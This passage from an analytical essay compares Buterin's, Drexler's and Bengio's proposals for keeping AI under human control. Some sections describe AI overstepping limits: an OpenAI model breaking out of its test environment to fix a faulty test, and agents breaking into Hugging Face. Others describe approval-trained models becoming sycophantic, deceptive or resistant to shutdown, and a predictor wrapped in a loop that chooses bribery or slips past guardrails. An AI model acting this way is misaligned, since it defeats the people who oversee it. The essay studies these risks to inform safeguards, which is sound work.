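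Each proposal can be read as a different change to the thought experiment. Buterin and the augmentation tradition would help the child grow up. Drexler would hire several adults, each for one short job, and have them check one another's work. Bengio would hire an adult who didn't want freedom and had no other stake in what the child did.

Suppose the system recommends keeping the vaccine from children under twelve because of dozens of interacting effects in the immune system. The director has two days to decide and can't follow the argument. Under the mech suit proposal, she can object at any time, but she has no grounds for objecting. In his March talk, Buterin described using AI to translate one community's ideas into language another understands, and asking it questions until he grasped the parts that mattered to him. This helps when the material isn't meant to deceive. But if the director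 has reason to doubt the system, she would be relying on it to explain its own recommendation honestly.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, doubted that a closer connection between human and machine would help. He said that nobody trying to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would build a machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas much of human intelligence evolved for politics, with its signals, deceptions and counter-deceptions. He added that AI developers already build the aeroplane around the bird, since they train their systems on what people have written and filmed. Buterin's point about training explains why human material is useful in building an AI, but gives less reason to think that a living person improves the finished system. He granted that competition might eventually favour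 AI without a human involved.

Drexler's director could ask three providers for plans and have other services criticize the plans. She wouldn't have to understand immunology, only judge an argument between experts, as ministers and juries do now. Like Buterin's second approver, the critics are useful only if they make different mistakes from the systems they check. Drexler also argues that developers can optimize an adviser for the results its advice would bring if followed, rather than for getting the advice accepted, which removes its incentive to manipulate the client. But he expects competition to favour appealing messages anyway, and the agency would add to that pressure if it kept renewing contracts with the providers whose advice it liked.

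A Scientist AI trained as Bengio intends would not gain from persuading the director either. She could read the statements that its Explainer had considered and query any of them, but she couldn't check them all. If the system had been right about the last fifty questions, she would be foolish to overrule it on the next one, and after a few years her approval might be a formality. She would still make the choices that depend on values, but the staff who wrote the questions would gain influence, because "Which plan saves the most lives?" and "Which plan saves the most years of life?" could have different answers.

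People disagree about whether this matters if the advice is good. In *d/acc*, Buterin lists "irreversible human disempowerment" as a danger alongside outright doom, so he counts it as a loss even if nobody dies. Wiblin didn't find the prospect so horrible. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults kept him safe and let him play even though he didn't understand what they were doing. Buterin pointed to people with tens of millions of dollars who could retire in comfort but keep working because they want to do bigger things. Wiblin answered that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. Buterin agreed that people differ on this.

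Someone who shares Wiblin's view could accept a Scientist AI whose advice people nearly always followed, provided it really was honest. Buterin would consider that a failure even if the advice was excellent.

### A few hands or many

Governments have always needed many people to watch and manage a population, which limits what a small group can do. Buterin fears that AI will remove this limit. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that similar methods could let "a 500-person political elite, or even a 5-person board" control a whole country. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify attendees with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest people days or weeks later. A health agency that tracked everyone's contacts during an epidemic could do the same.

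Nielsen was puzzled that this hadn't already happened on a larger scale. He wrote that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about that country's citizens, and that he is horrified by how much of his life it can see, yet it doesn't behave like a secret police force. He was largely unconvinced by the usual explanations, that Apple has no power to imprison anyone and that customers can leave. So having the means to control people doesn't always lead to control, but since nobody is sure why, it would be unwise to count on that.

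Buterin also distrusts governments that people might think of as benign. He told Wiblin that people may accept their own government running the world's only superintelligence, but would feel differently about a major government picked at random. Wiblin was more inclined to trust authority than Buterin, who was born in Russia, and put this down to growing up in Australia.

The alternative is a balance in which every country, company and person has an AI. Buterin already doubted this balance in 2023, when he told Wiblin that it depends on how AI's abilities grow. If two AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. Suppose an AI's ability x grows at a rate of x², so that doubling its ability quadruples its growth rate. If one AI starts at 1 and its rival at 1.1, the stronger one reaches 110 by the time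 the weaker one reaches 10. A sudden discovery could open up a gap even faster. Whether AI will follow any such curve is unknown, but mech suits would spread power only if the suits stayed roughly equal. In May 2026, Buterin and colleagues discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. Such systems would have to keep the suits roughly equal, among other things.

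Drexler's proposal spreads power if the agency can choose among many providers and switch easily between them. In 2019 he expected specialized systems to supply specialized services. Language models have since turned out to be general, so one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. A hundred services may therefore depend on three or four models, and whoever controls those models could influence all hundred. Nielsen is very skeptical that power over AI will stay divided, since markets for information often end up with one or a few winners. Oversight bodies could at least check each service against its stated task and limits.

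Bengio's group says more about what a safe system should be like than about who should own it. LawZero is a nonprofit, but that settles ownership only for its own version. Lu and Bengio argue that no single organization or country sees enough failures to identify every new risk, so countries should collect evidence in a common form and share it. That would spread knowledge about the systems without spreading control of them. With a guardrail, a single company might set the limits for thousands of agencies and hospitals, which would concentrate control. The Scientist AI might also help people build a safe superintelligent agent to defend against dangerous ones. As a predictor, it could not advise them on who deserves to command that agent, and whoever commanded it would have more power than any government has today.

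Access to augmentation depends heavily on its form. Buterin points out that a divide already exists between people who can use ChatGPT and people who can't. Cheap software may narrow some gaps, since he finds that AI helps him most in fields where he is a beginner. He hadn't written a browser extension in ten years, and AI helped him make one he couldn't have made alone. Brain implants and embryo selection would cost far more, and a child can't undo the parents' choice of embryo. Implants also raise the question of ownership. Buterin asked Wiblin whether people would want Microsoft and Google, or Huawei, to upload their minds.

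Buterin told Wiblin that if superintelligence is going to run the world, it should be human superintelligence. Most people presumably wouldn't be among the first to have it. If the health agency's scientists were enhanced and the public wasn't, people would depend on them as a child depends on an adult, accepting advice they couldn't assess from human experts with their own interests.

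## What each proposal forbids, and by what means

Buterin, Drexler and Bengio object to different features of AI agents, so they would disagree about which systems are acceptable. Six examples show where they would differ, assuming each system runs on a very capable general model.

### Six systems, judged by each proposal

In the table, "stated" means that the proposal gives a verdict on that kind of system, though not always on the exact example. "Inferred" means that the verdict follows from the proposal's definitions.

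| System | Mech suits | AI services | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering one question | Accept (stated) | Accept (inferred) | Object to its training (stated) |
| Coding assistant that a person steers as it types | Accept (stated) | Accept (inferred) | Object to its training (inferred) |
| Coding agent working alone for a day on a bounded task | Reject (inferred) | Accept (inferred) | Accept only behind a guardrail (inferred) |
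| Predictor that a program queries in a loop to choose actions | Depends how often a person steps in (inferred) | Accept if the goal is bounded (inferred) | Treat as an agent that needs a guardrail (stated) |
| Guardrail that blocks another AI with no human present | Accept only as an extra check (inferred) | Accept (inferred) | Accept (stated) |
| Agent with its own money and no end date | Reject (stated) | Not a service (inferred) | Reject (stated) |

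The table has no column for augmentation because nobody in that tradition wrote a rule that any of these systems could break. The steered coding assistant is the system Engelbart would most readily have called augmentation, but he didn't forbid the others.

Drexler, Buterin and Bengio would all object to the agent with its own money, but they would want different changes. The agent can pay for its own computing, so it doesn't need anyone's consent to keep running, and Bengio and colleagues note that an AI without robots could pay people to act for it. A fixed budget and an end date would meet most of Drexler's objection. Buterin's objection would weaken if a person reviewed the agent's decisions every few minutes. Bengio's would remain after both changes, because the agent would still choose its actions for their effects.

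The least expected disagreement is over chatbots. Buterin likes them, and giving one answer is about as bounded as a task can be. Bengio's group objects to the way companies train them, because rewarding answers that people approve of teaches a system to please. In their 2026 paper, they cite flattery that confirms the dangerous beliefs of psychologically vulnerable users. They worry that the same training could make a more capable system deceptive or resistant to being shut down. They don't ask anyone to switch chatbots off, and their own short-term plan adapts existing language models into guardrails.

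An inspector would therefore need the training records for Bengio's proposal, a description of the task and its budget for Drexler's, and a log of when people stepped in for Buterin's, and the same model could pass one inspection and fail another.

The day-long coding agent passes Drexler's test and fails Buterin's, but a small change could shift either result. If the agent fixed forty listed bugs in eight hours and showed its owner each fix as it went, she would see one every twelve minutes on average, which is closer to a mech suit. If she told it to "keep this program free of bugs" instead of "fix these forty bugs", Drexler would have reason to object, even though the agent might do the same things on its first day.

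Neither change would satisfy Bengio's group. They allow narrow agents but wouldn't allow this one, because they list programming among the skills that would make an uncontrolled AI dangerous, and a general model isn't narrow even if it's used only to write code.

A guardrail that works unattended is central to Bengio's plan, and the argument for leaving people out is speed. An agent that proposes twenty actions a minute proposes 9,600 in an eight-hour day. If a person had to approve each one, either the agent would slow down enormously or the person would stop reading. A guardrail could instead pass only the doubtful cases to a person. If one action in a hundred were doubtful, that would be 96 a day, or one every five minutes, which Buterin would probably accept.

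When no human is present, the guardrail needs a safe fallback for uncertain cases. Blocking works for an email but not for a steering command in a car at motorway speed. Bengio and colleagues suggest handing over to a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits, and in their 2026 paper they say agents need a cautious default action.

Buterin does not object to automatic checks in themselves. His own sandbox blocks programs without asking him, and *d/acc* opens with a story set in 2042 in which people's AI assistants check mathematical proofs that the software protecting their health data works. These checks have definite answers, such as whether a file is on the sandbox's list or whether a proof is valid. A guardrail has to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and Buterin wants a person involved in that kind of judgement.

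### How permitted parts make a forbidden whole

A rule about individual systems can miss what people build out of them. Each of the three authors faces a version of this problem.

Suppose a company buys four services. One forecasts demand, another proposes plans, a third carries out the chosen plan and a fourth measures the results. Each has a budget and stops within an hour. A ten-line script starts them again every morning, gives them the previous day's results and tells the planning service to raise revenue. The system as a whole then has an open-ended goal, although none of the four services has one.

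Drexler argues that a system of AI services is not equivalent to a single agent pursuing one goal. Each provider may behave like an agent, but the group need not, and he considers collusion among AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt. He makes a similar argument about planning, where a high-level design task divides into subtasks that don't resemble an agent's work and human oversight adds value to the result. He concedes that AI design systems match the classic pattern from which people expect dangerous agents to emerge, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

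This is a good answer to the claim that a large enough collection of services must turn into an agent. It doesn't help with the company, where someone has deliberately connected the services so that they act as one without having to collude. To be consistent, Drexler would have to apply his limits to the whole arrangement as well as its parts. The script would need its own budget and end date, although it is the part an inspector would be most likely to overlook. Bengio and colleagues worry more about collusion than Drexler does, and warn that even narrow AI systems might collude.

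Bengio's version of the problem starts with an honest predictor. A short program can turn it into an agent as follows:

1. For each available action a, the program asks for Q(G | c, do(a)). This is the predictor's probability that goal G comes about if someone takes action a, given c, the record of what has happened so far.
2. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
3. It adds the result to c and starts again.

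Suppose the goal is to get a building permit by June. The predictor gives a 42% chance of success for filing the standard application, 47% for hiring an architect first and 61% for bribing the inspector. Even if all three figures are accurate, the program chooses the bribe. The preference for getting the permit is in the second step, not in the predictor.

Bengio's group proposes putting a guardrail inside the loop, so that the program discards any action too likely to cause a named harm. If bribery is on the list of harms, the program rules out paying a bribe and hires the architect instead.

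A guardrail is harder to rely on when the program searches widely. Suppose the program considers a million plans, 100,000 of them harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. Ten harmful plans get through, and if harmful shortcuts tend to work better than honest methods, the best-scoring plan left may well be one of them. The 2025 paper warns that sampling plans with a high chance of success might mimic maximizing a reward, and that a goal that is hard to achieve within the safety rules might lead the system to loopholes. The 2026 argument doesn't cover such agents, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its guarantee holds when several predictors interact. So they recommend a guardrail for the loop but have not shown that it would be enough.

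A mech suit can become an agent through its user's own choices. A user might at first approve every message it sends, later approve them in daily batches, and eventually tell it to handle her correspondence until further notice. Buterin's *d/acc* describes AI that "responds regularly to user intent", but sets no minimum interval, so the suit still fits the description because it has done what she intended throughout.

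Buterin's spending limits and second approvals would slow users' drift toward leaving their AI unsupervised, but users set both and can loosen them. His stronger answer is legal liability, because users who have to pay for the harm their AI does risk their own money when they stop watching it.

### Liability for users, companies and owners of hijacked machines

Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules partly because rules go out of date quickly. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB-1047, that required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train. He thought critics were wrong to call it a threat to open-source AI. But the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for only $6 million, and some newer models shifted much of their computing from training to use. Liability makes people pay for damage, so lawmakers don't need to predict which models will be dangerous.

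He considers three usual targets for liability. Users run the AI, deployers offer it as a service, and developers build it. He thinks liability on users creates the best incentives, because users decide exactly how the AI is used, while developers may have little idea. It also avoids some side effects of developer liability, since developers who feared lawsuits might keep their models secret, demand identity documents, monitor their customers or shut out whole regions of the world.

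Holding users liable may not work when they are anonymous or have no money. Buterin replies that a developer's average customer is big enough to sue, so developers would still have to offer products that don't expose customers to ruinous claims. He accepts that this only partly solves the problem, so he would hold deployers and developers liable too.

Open-source models raise a further difficulty, because their developers can't control what others do with them. Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway. He suggests a general principle that is in effect a tax on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use a share of it, say 20%, for purposes that society sets.

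Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to make owners and operators liable when an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do something catastrophic. Hospitals, power companies and laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure their systems. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* recalled the alarm after OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI developed and ran the agents itself, so it would have been liable as user, deployer and developer. If the agents had then used Hugging Face's machines to cause a catastrophe, Buterin's rule would have made Hugging Face liable too.

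Such liability is harsh on the victim of a break-in, especially a small hospital that can't afford good security. It also can't make anyone pay more than they own, so the largest disasters would remain mostly uncompensated, and nobody could sue after the worst of them. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach militaries either.

Making users liable gives people a reason to build mech suits, but an agent that supports itself with its own money may have no user. A court would then have to find whoever launched it, the company that built the model, or the owners of the computers it ran on. If the launcher was anonymous and the model open-source, only the owners of the computers might be left.

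### A pause built into the hardware

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of wartime effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

He would put a secure chip in new industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so authorizing one would authorize them all. A government could not quietly exempt its own army, as it could under a law that told companies to switch off. Inspectors could check machines at random, and if the scheme also required a public record of the signatures, anyone could verify that they had been published.

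Buterin contrasts this scheme with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants the United States to gain a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin would rather put everyone under the same limit. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending his scheme to laptops.

If this cut fell evenly, a training run that takes three months on all of a company's chips would take 30 months on a tenth of the computing power, which is longer than the pause. With only 1% left, the run would take 25 years.

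Existing chips lack the secure part, which limits how much a pause could cut. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new industrial hardware has the secure part. After three years the older machines would still supply an eighth of the total, so a pause could cut at most 87.5%. It would take more than three years to reach Buterin's 90%, and nearly seven to reach 99%. He wrote the proposal for a world in which superintelligence might arrive in five years, so governments would have to start almost at once.

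The pause would also stop industrial machines regardless of whether they run agents, Bengio's guardrails or a hospital's software. Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could cause a shutdown or threaten to. Buterin distrusts central authorities, yet his proposal would give these bodies a lot of power. He argues that the ability to pause does little harm to developers until it is needed, and that a tenfold or hundredfold cut in computing power could decide whether people defeat a runaway AI.

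He admits that liability and the pause both have gaps and are only temporary. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. A pause would therefore only give people time to build the defences that d/acc calls for.

### Drexler's advice to designers

Drexler bans very little. He presents the services model partly as a description of how developers already build AI and partly as a recommendation, and he calls following it desirable, natural and practical. The model relies on ordinary engineering choices, such as restricting a system's resources and information and having other AI systems criticize and monitor its work.

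If companies start selling open-ended agents, Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services becomes less accurate as a description. Its recommendation still stands, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. Drexler argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value that services can't. He also accepts that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that his approach mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but doesn't solve it. Someone with access to these services could assemble an agent with its own money, and nothing in Drexler's report would stop them.

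### Bengio's rules for training, and for governments

Bengio's strictest rule, consequence invariance, applies inside the laboratory and excludes the usual methods of training on human approval. Bengio and colleagues offer one way to build the rule into the training objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

J is the score that training tries to reduce, and D is the fixed set of data. The first term improves Q_past, the predictor's explanations of the data. The second improves Q_future, its forecasts, using those explanations. The stop-gradient symbol, sg, means that training on the forecasts can't change the explanations. This prevents the system from adopting a belief about the past because it leads to convenient forecasts. An auditor with access to the code could check for this separation, but the group hasn't yet analysed whether it is enough to satisfy the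 formal definition of consequence invariance.

A second rule requires the program around the predictor to choose between answers only by explicit criteria that people have audited. These two rules bind only developers who build a Scientist AI, so a company that trains agents by reinforcement learning instead does not break them.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse, or with people turning the predictor into an agent, so they also called for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk before taking it when the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. They conceded that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from hostile actors but not remove it.

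Bengio's public position is now stronger. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he wanted companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 he compared AI to nuclear weapons and said the world must govern it through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He added that all companies, particularly American ones, must comply with future restrictions. The next day, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million, about seven times the donations it had at its launch. Governments have therefore begun to fund his alternative, which is easier than restricting its competitors.

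Bengio doesn't want to forbid agents forever. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, he told a conference in Montreal that non-agentic systems should serve as guardrails for eventually developing safe agents.

He also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how public support would be measured.

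The statement defines its target by ability rather than agency, so it would permit a weak agent with its own money. Until both conditions were met, it would forbid a superintelligent Scientist AI, as well as Drexler's services if they became collectively superintelligent. It is less clear whether it would forbid Buterin's last stage, in which people and machines together form a superintelligence, because the statement is about AI that outperforms people and he wants people to be part of the system. His own pause would last a year or two, whereas the statement's ban would last until its conditions were met.

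Intelligence augmentation has no comparable means of enforcement, because its proponents wanted to build things and saw little to prohibit. Existing laws and regulations restrict it instead. A company needs approval from medical regulators to test electrodes in people's brains, and many countries prohibit editing the genes of embryos that will become children.

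## How each proposal meets competition from AI agents

All of these limits cost something, and a company or an army that ignores them avoids the cost. Competitive pressure is the incentive to give AI more autonomy because rivals who do so may gain an advantage. It supports an argument against all four proposals:

1. AI agents outperform AI that only advises people or waits for them.
2. Companies and countries that refuse to use agents therefore lose ground to those that use them.
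3. No agreement will hold everyone back.
4. So agents will end up doing most of the important work, however good the safer designs are.

### Branwen's case for agents

The best-known version comes from the independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

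Branwen's economic reason is that people want results more than advice, as a driver would rather be at her destination than have directions to it. Having a person approve each step also slows the machine down, and the faster the machine, the more there is to gain from removing the person. Branwen thinks this could justify replacing the person even with an AI that is worse in other respects. He also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning. One of its developers called the new system the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, because it could lead viewers "toward a different state". The gain therefore came from goal-directedness in Bengio's sense.

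His other reason is that agents learn better. A photo classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat should ask for more cats, but a passive one takes whatever data it gets. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but it needed games against itself to go further.

Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does, because the agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof requires conditions such as enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting. Even when those conditions hold, it compares only the best that each kind of system could achieve. A company can't use it to determine which is better for a given budget, or how much damage the agent will do while it learns.

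Bengio would not object to much of what Branwen counts as action, such as a network choosing which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a problem. Bengio's Explainer already makes choices of this kind. A Scientist AI's disadvantage is in gathering new data from the world, because it can only suggest experiments for people to run.

Since 2016, language models have shown how much a system can learn by predicting a fixed body of text. Some researchers conclude that a large predictor will do most of the intellectual work, with a thin agent layer on top. This weakens Branwen's claim that the most intelligent systems must be agents throughout, although more of the recent gains have come from training after the prediction stage. It doesn't weaken his forecast that people will want agents, because the agent layer is easy to add.

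*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that wanting obedient tools isn't enough for AI companies to get them, because training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more persistent. Its example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If this is right, even a company that preferred tools might end up with something closer to an agent.

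### What a person's delay costs

Branwen gives the example of a program that trades shares within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a share h of a job goes at human pace and the machine does the rest s times as fast as a person. A job that would take a person one day now takes h days of her time plus (1 − h)/s days of machine time, so

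speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share of the work at human pace | Machine 10 times as fast | Machine 100 times as fast | Machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If a person keeps a tenth of the work, raising the machine's speed from 100 to 1,000 times the person's makes the two together only slightly faster. The same improvement makes a rival's unsupervised agent ten times as fast.

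This is a serious problem for constant steering. Suppose a job would take a person eight hours and the machine is 100 times as fast. Working alone, the machine finishes in just under five minutes. If the user of a mech suit is willing to take twice that long, she has about five minutes for steering. That is enough for 29 rounds of ten seconds each, the time it took in the earlier example to read a suggestion, decide and type a correction. Between rounds the machine does about 16 minutes' worth of human work, which she then has ten seconds to take in and judge.

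A brain-computer interface would only partly close the gap. If it removed the reading and typing, a round would take five seconds. A user who had spent 10% of the original working time on steering would now spend 5%, and her speed-up would rise from about 9 times to 17 times. The agent would still be about six times as fast as she was.

However, if an unsupervised agent's work is usable only half the time and it has to start again otherwise, its average speed falls from 100 to 50, which a person can match by doing 1% of the work herself and leaving the rest to the machine. Starting again is possible only if somebody notices the failure and it has done no harm. The formula also assumes that the machine waits while the person thinks. Instead, the machine could carry on with its best guess and discard the work if she objects, or she could steer several machines in turn. Both would recover some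 speed by letting each machine get further ahead of her, which lengthens what Buterin calls the feedback distance.

Most jobs are also slowed by things other than people. Suppose a vaccine project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent growing cells and waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond. An agent 100 times as fast as a person could cut the other 40 days to less than half a day and finish in just over 60. A team that kept ten days of decisions for people would finish in just over 70. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest in entirely digital work, such as trading, programming and hacking, and much weaker where laboratories, building sites or courts set the pace.

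### How long people and machines are better together

The augmentation tradition depends on a person with a machine doing better than a machine alone. Chess has the longest record on this question. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced a form of the game in which players may consult a program, and a player paired with a program came to be known as a centaur. Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers, and *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight large ones between 2005 and 2008. In an early one, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers knocked out the entries that relied mainly on machines, except for an outsider called ZackS, who won the event.

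Branwen describes how the human role then shrank. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were often not grandmasters chose among moves suggested by several programs. From around 2007, he writes, more and more wins came from the opposing human's mistakes, sometimes just a click on the wrong square. People were left mostly with preparing the opening moves.

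The decline was probably slower than that. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that Anson Williams and his helpers won a two-month event with 30 entrants, in which any entrant could let a program play a round unaided. In 2018 a tournament player still argued, in ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, that the strongest player in the world was a centaur.

Jon Edwards, a world champion in correspondence chess, described in American Chess Magazine (2023) what a person could still add. Correspondence players can use computers freely and take days over a move. Edwards gave up a favourite defence because the programs' judgement was better than his own taste. He aimed instead for positions with fixed pawns and room for long manoeuvres, even when the program rated them exactly equal. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he wrote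 that the powerful new engines that followed the arrival of neural networks had changed everything. Stronger play also leads to more draws. The Spectator Australia notes that the leading championship for chess programs now starts games from unbalanced positions to avoid too many of them.

Licklider expected people and computers to need each other only for an interim period, which in chess lasted roughly two decades. The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and, unlike in most businesses, waiting for a person is no disadvantage.

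Experiments on other tasks show a pattern similar to the one in chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

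When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One group of researchers used the same study design to test people on spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

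A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. That shortfall is somewhat larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the studies differ too much for this to count as a trend. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step and calls this a sanity check.

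In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so they tested approval more than continuous steering. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI predictions in radiology did not improve doctors' average performance because the doctors gave them too little weight. Any design that relies on a person's final say could have the same problem. The evidence is more favourable to Buterin's picture-editing example. In tasks where people created something, the 2024 combinations gained 0.19 over the better of the person or the AI alone, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. In the 2026 paper, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues say that such comparisons can't establish causes. That arrangement is closer to Drexler's division of work than to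 a mech suit.

So augmentation can compete well with AI agents wherever people are still better than the AI. Once the AI overtakes people at a task, involving a person is likely to make performance worse. It may still be worth keeping her involved, because these experiments measured average accuracy, speed or quality, and a person who slightly lowers the average could prevent a disaster. But competitors who left her out would save money until the disaster happened.

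### Buterin's reply: join the faster system

Buterin accepts more of the argument than the others do. He wrote in 2023 that under competition, civilizations in which people let AI take the lead will outperform those in which people insist on control. His example is *Star Trek*, in which human crews command starships with very capable computers. He thinks human command may be only a stage, lasting perhaps a decade before the ships fly themselves and no longer need corridors or artificial gravity for a crew. In *d/acc* he adds that, without totalitarian control, a slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked for a time in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation.

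He therefore denies that the choice is between slow people and fast agents. In his view, people who merge with the machine can be part of whatever wins. Better interfaces alone are not enough, because the delay formula implies that a person can approach an agent's speed only if the share of work done at human pace falls towards zero. That again raises the doubt about whether a merged person would still be in control.

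His programme of defensive technology is another answer, and it doesn't require winning a race. A slower society can live next to a faster one if attacking it is hard enough. If machines work 100 times as fast as people, a society that keeps 10% of the work for people takes about 11 times as long to do the same work as a rival that keeps none. If attacks depended only on how much work each side could do, defence would have to be about 11 times as easy as attack. Nobody knows whether that is possible in biology or computing. Defensive technology also protects people only against attacks, so air filters and secure chips don't help a company whose competitor does the same work at a tenth of the price.

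Liability would make unsupervised agents more expensive for anyone the courts can reach. His hardware pause would gain a year or two. He calls both measures temporary, so his long-term answer depends on the merger.

### Drexler's reply: speed within limits

Drexler disputes that refusing open-ended agents means losing ground. Customers pay for fast, automated work, and a service can provide that without involving a person until the task is done. The customer spends time only on setting the task and judging the result. If that takes her half an hour for a job that would have taken her 50 hours, her part is 1% of the original time, and a machine that does the rest 100 times as fast still lets her finish the job about 50 times as fast.

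Bounded services have a disadvantage because the user has to decide what she wants next, though another service could suggest options, whereas an open-ended agent finds its own next job. She can reduce her share of the work by setting larger tasks, so competition will push users to do so. Drexler's limits don't include a maximum task size, and a bounded task that runs for a year would be hard to tell apart from an open-ended one.

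Branwen cites Drexler's 2019 report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The leading models are general, but a general model can also work within a fixed budget and deadline, so the rest of Drexler's argument still holds. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment is a harder case, because it went beyond its limits even though its task was bounded. The limits therefore have to be in the surrounding software and hardware, where the model can't change them.

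Drexler expects some people to go beyond AI services. The online forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

For this reason he also needs rivals to cooperate. He thinks the size of the possible gains makes that more likely, because a country has more to lose by gambling for a bigger share. Suppose two countries each have one unit of wealth, and AI could raise the total to 1,000. If they cooperate, each gets 500, which is about nine doublings of its wealth. If one races, it either wins all 1,000, about ten doublings, or loses and stays where it was. A country that values every doubling equally should race only if its chance of winning is above 90%. If AI could raise the total only to four, a chance above 50% would be enough.

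This works for countries that want to be rich. But a government that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival gains nothing when both grow 500-fold, and governments often think about military power this way. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was keeping to the deal.

### Bengio's reply: guard the agents

Bengio and colleagues expect others to build agents, and propose a guardrail that works at machine speed. Suppose the guardrail uses as much computing power as the agent it checks. The same budget then buys half as much work, and the speed-up falls from 100 to 50. If the guardrail also passes 1% of the work to a person, the speed-up is about 34. That is a third of what an unguarded agent achieves, but almost four times what a person achieves by keeping 10% of the work. A company could accept this if its customers or the law required a guardrail, but someone would first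 have to build one as capable as the agent.

A company that builds a Scientist AI also gives up an easy way to improve it. Branwen suggests that Google Maps might be a "secret agent". Google presumably tries out variations on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and revenue, so the service as a whole would pursue a goal even though each request for directions is just a calculation. Consequence invariance forbids that kind of selection, so a company that obeyed it couldn't tune its product to users' reactions, while its competitors could.

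Bengio's group also plans to build safer agents on top of the predictor, conceding that people will want agents. Public money, such as LawZero's new grants, can pay for a design that the market would not choose. But it can't stop a company from choosing something faster, so Bengio also calls for laws and treaties. His proposal depends more than Drexler's on agreements being kept.

### What autonomy cost in 2026

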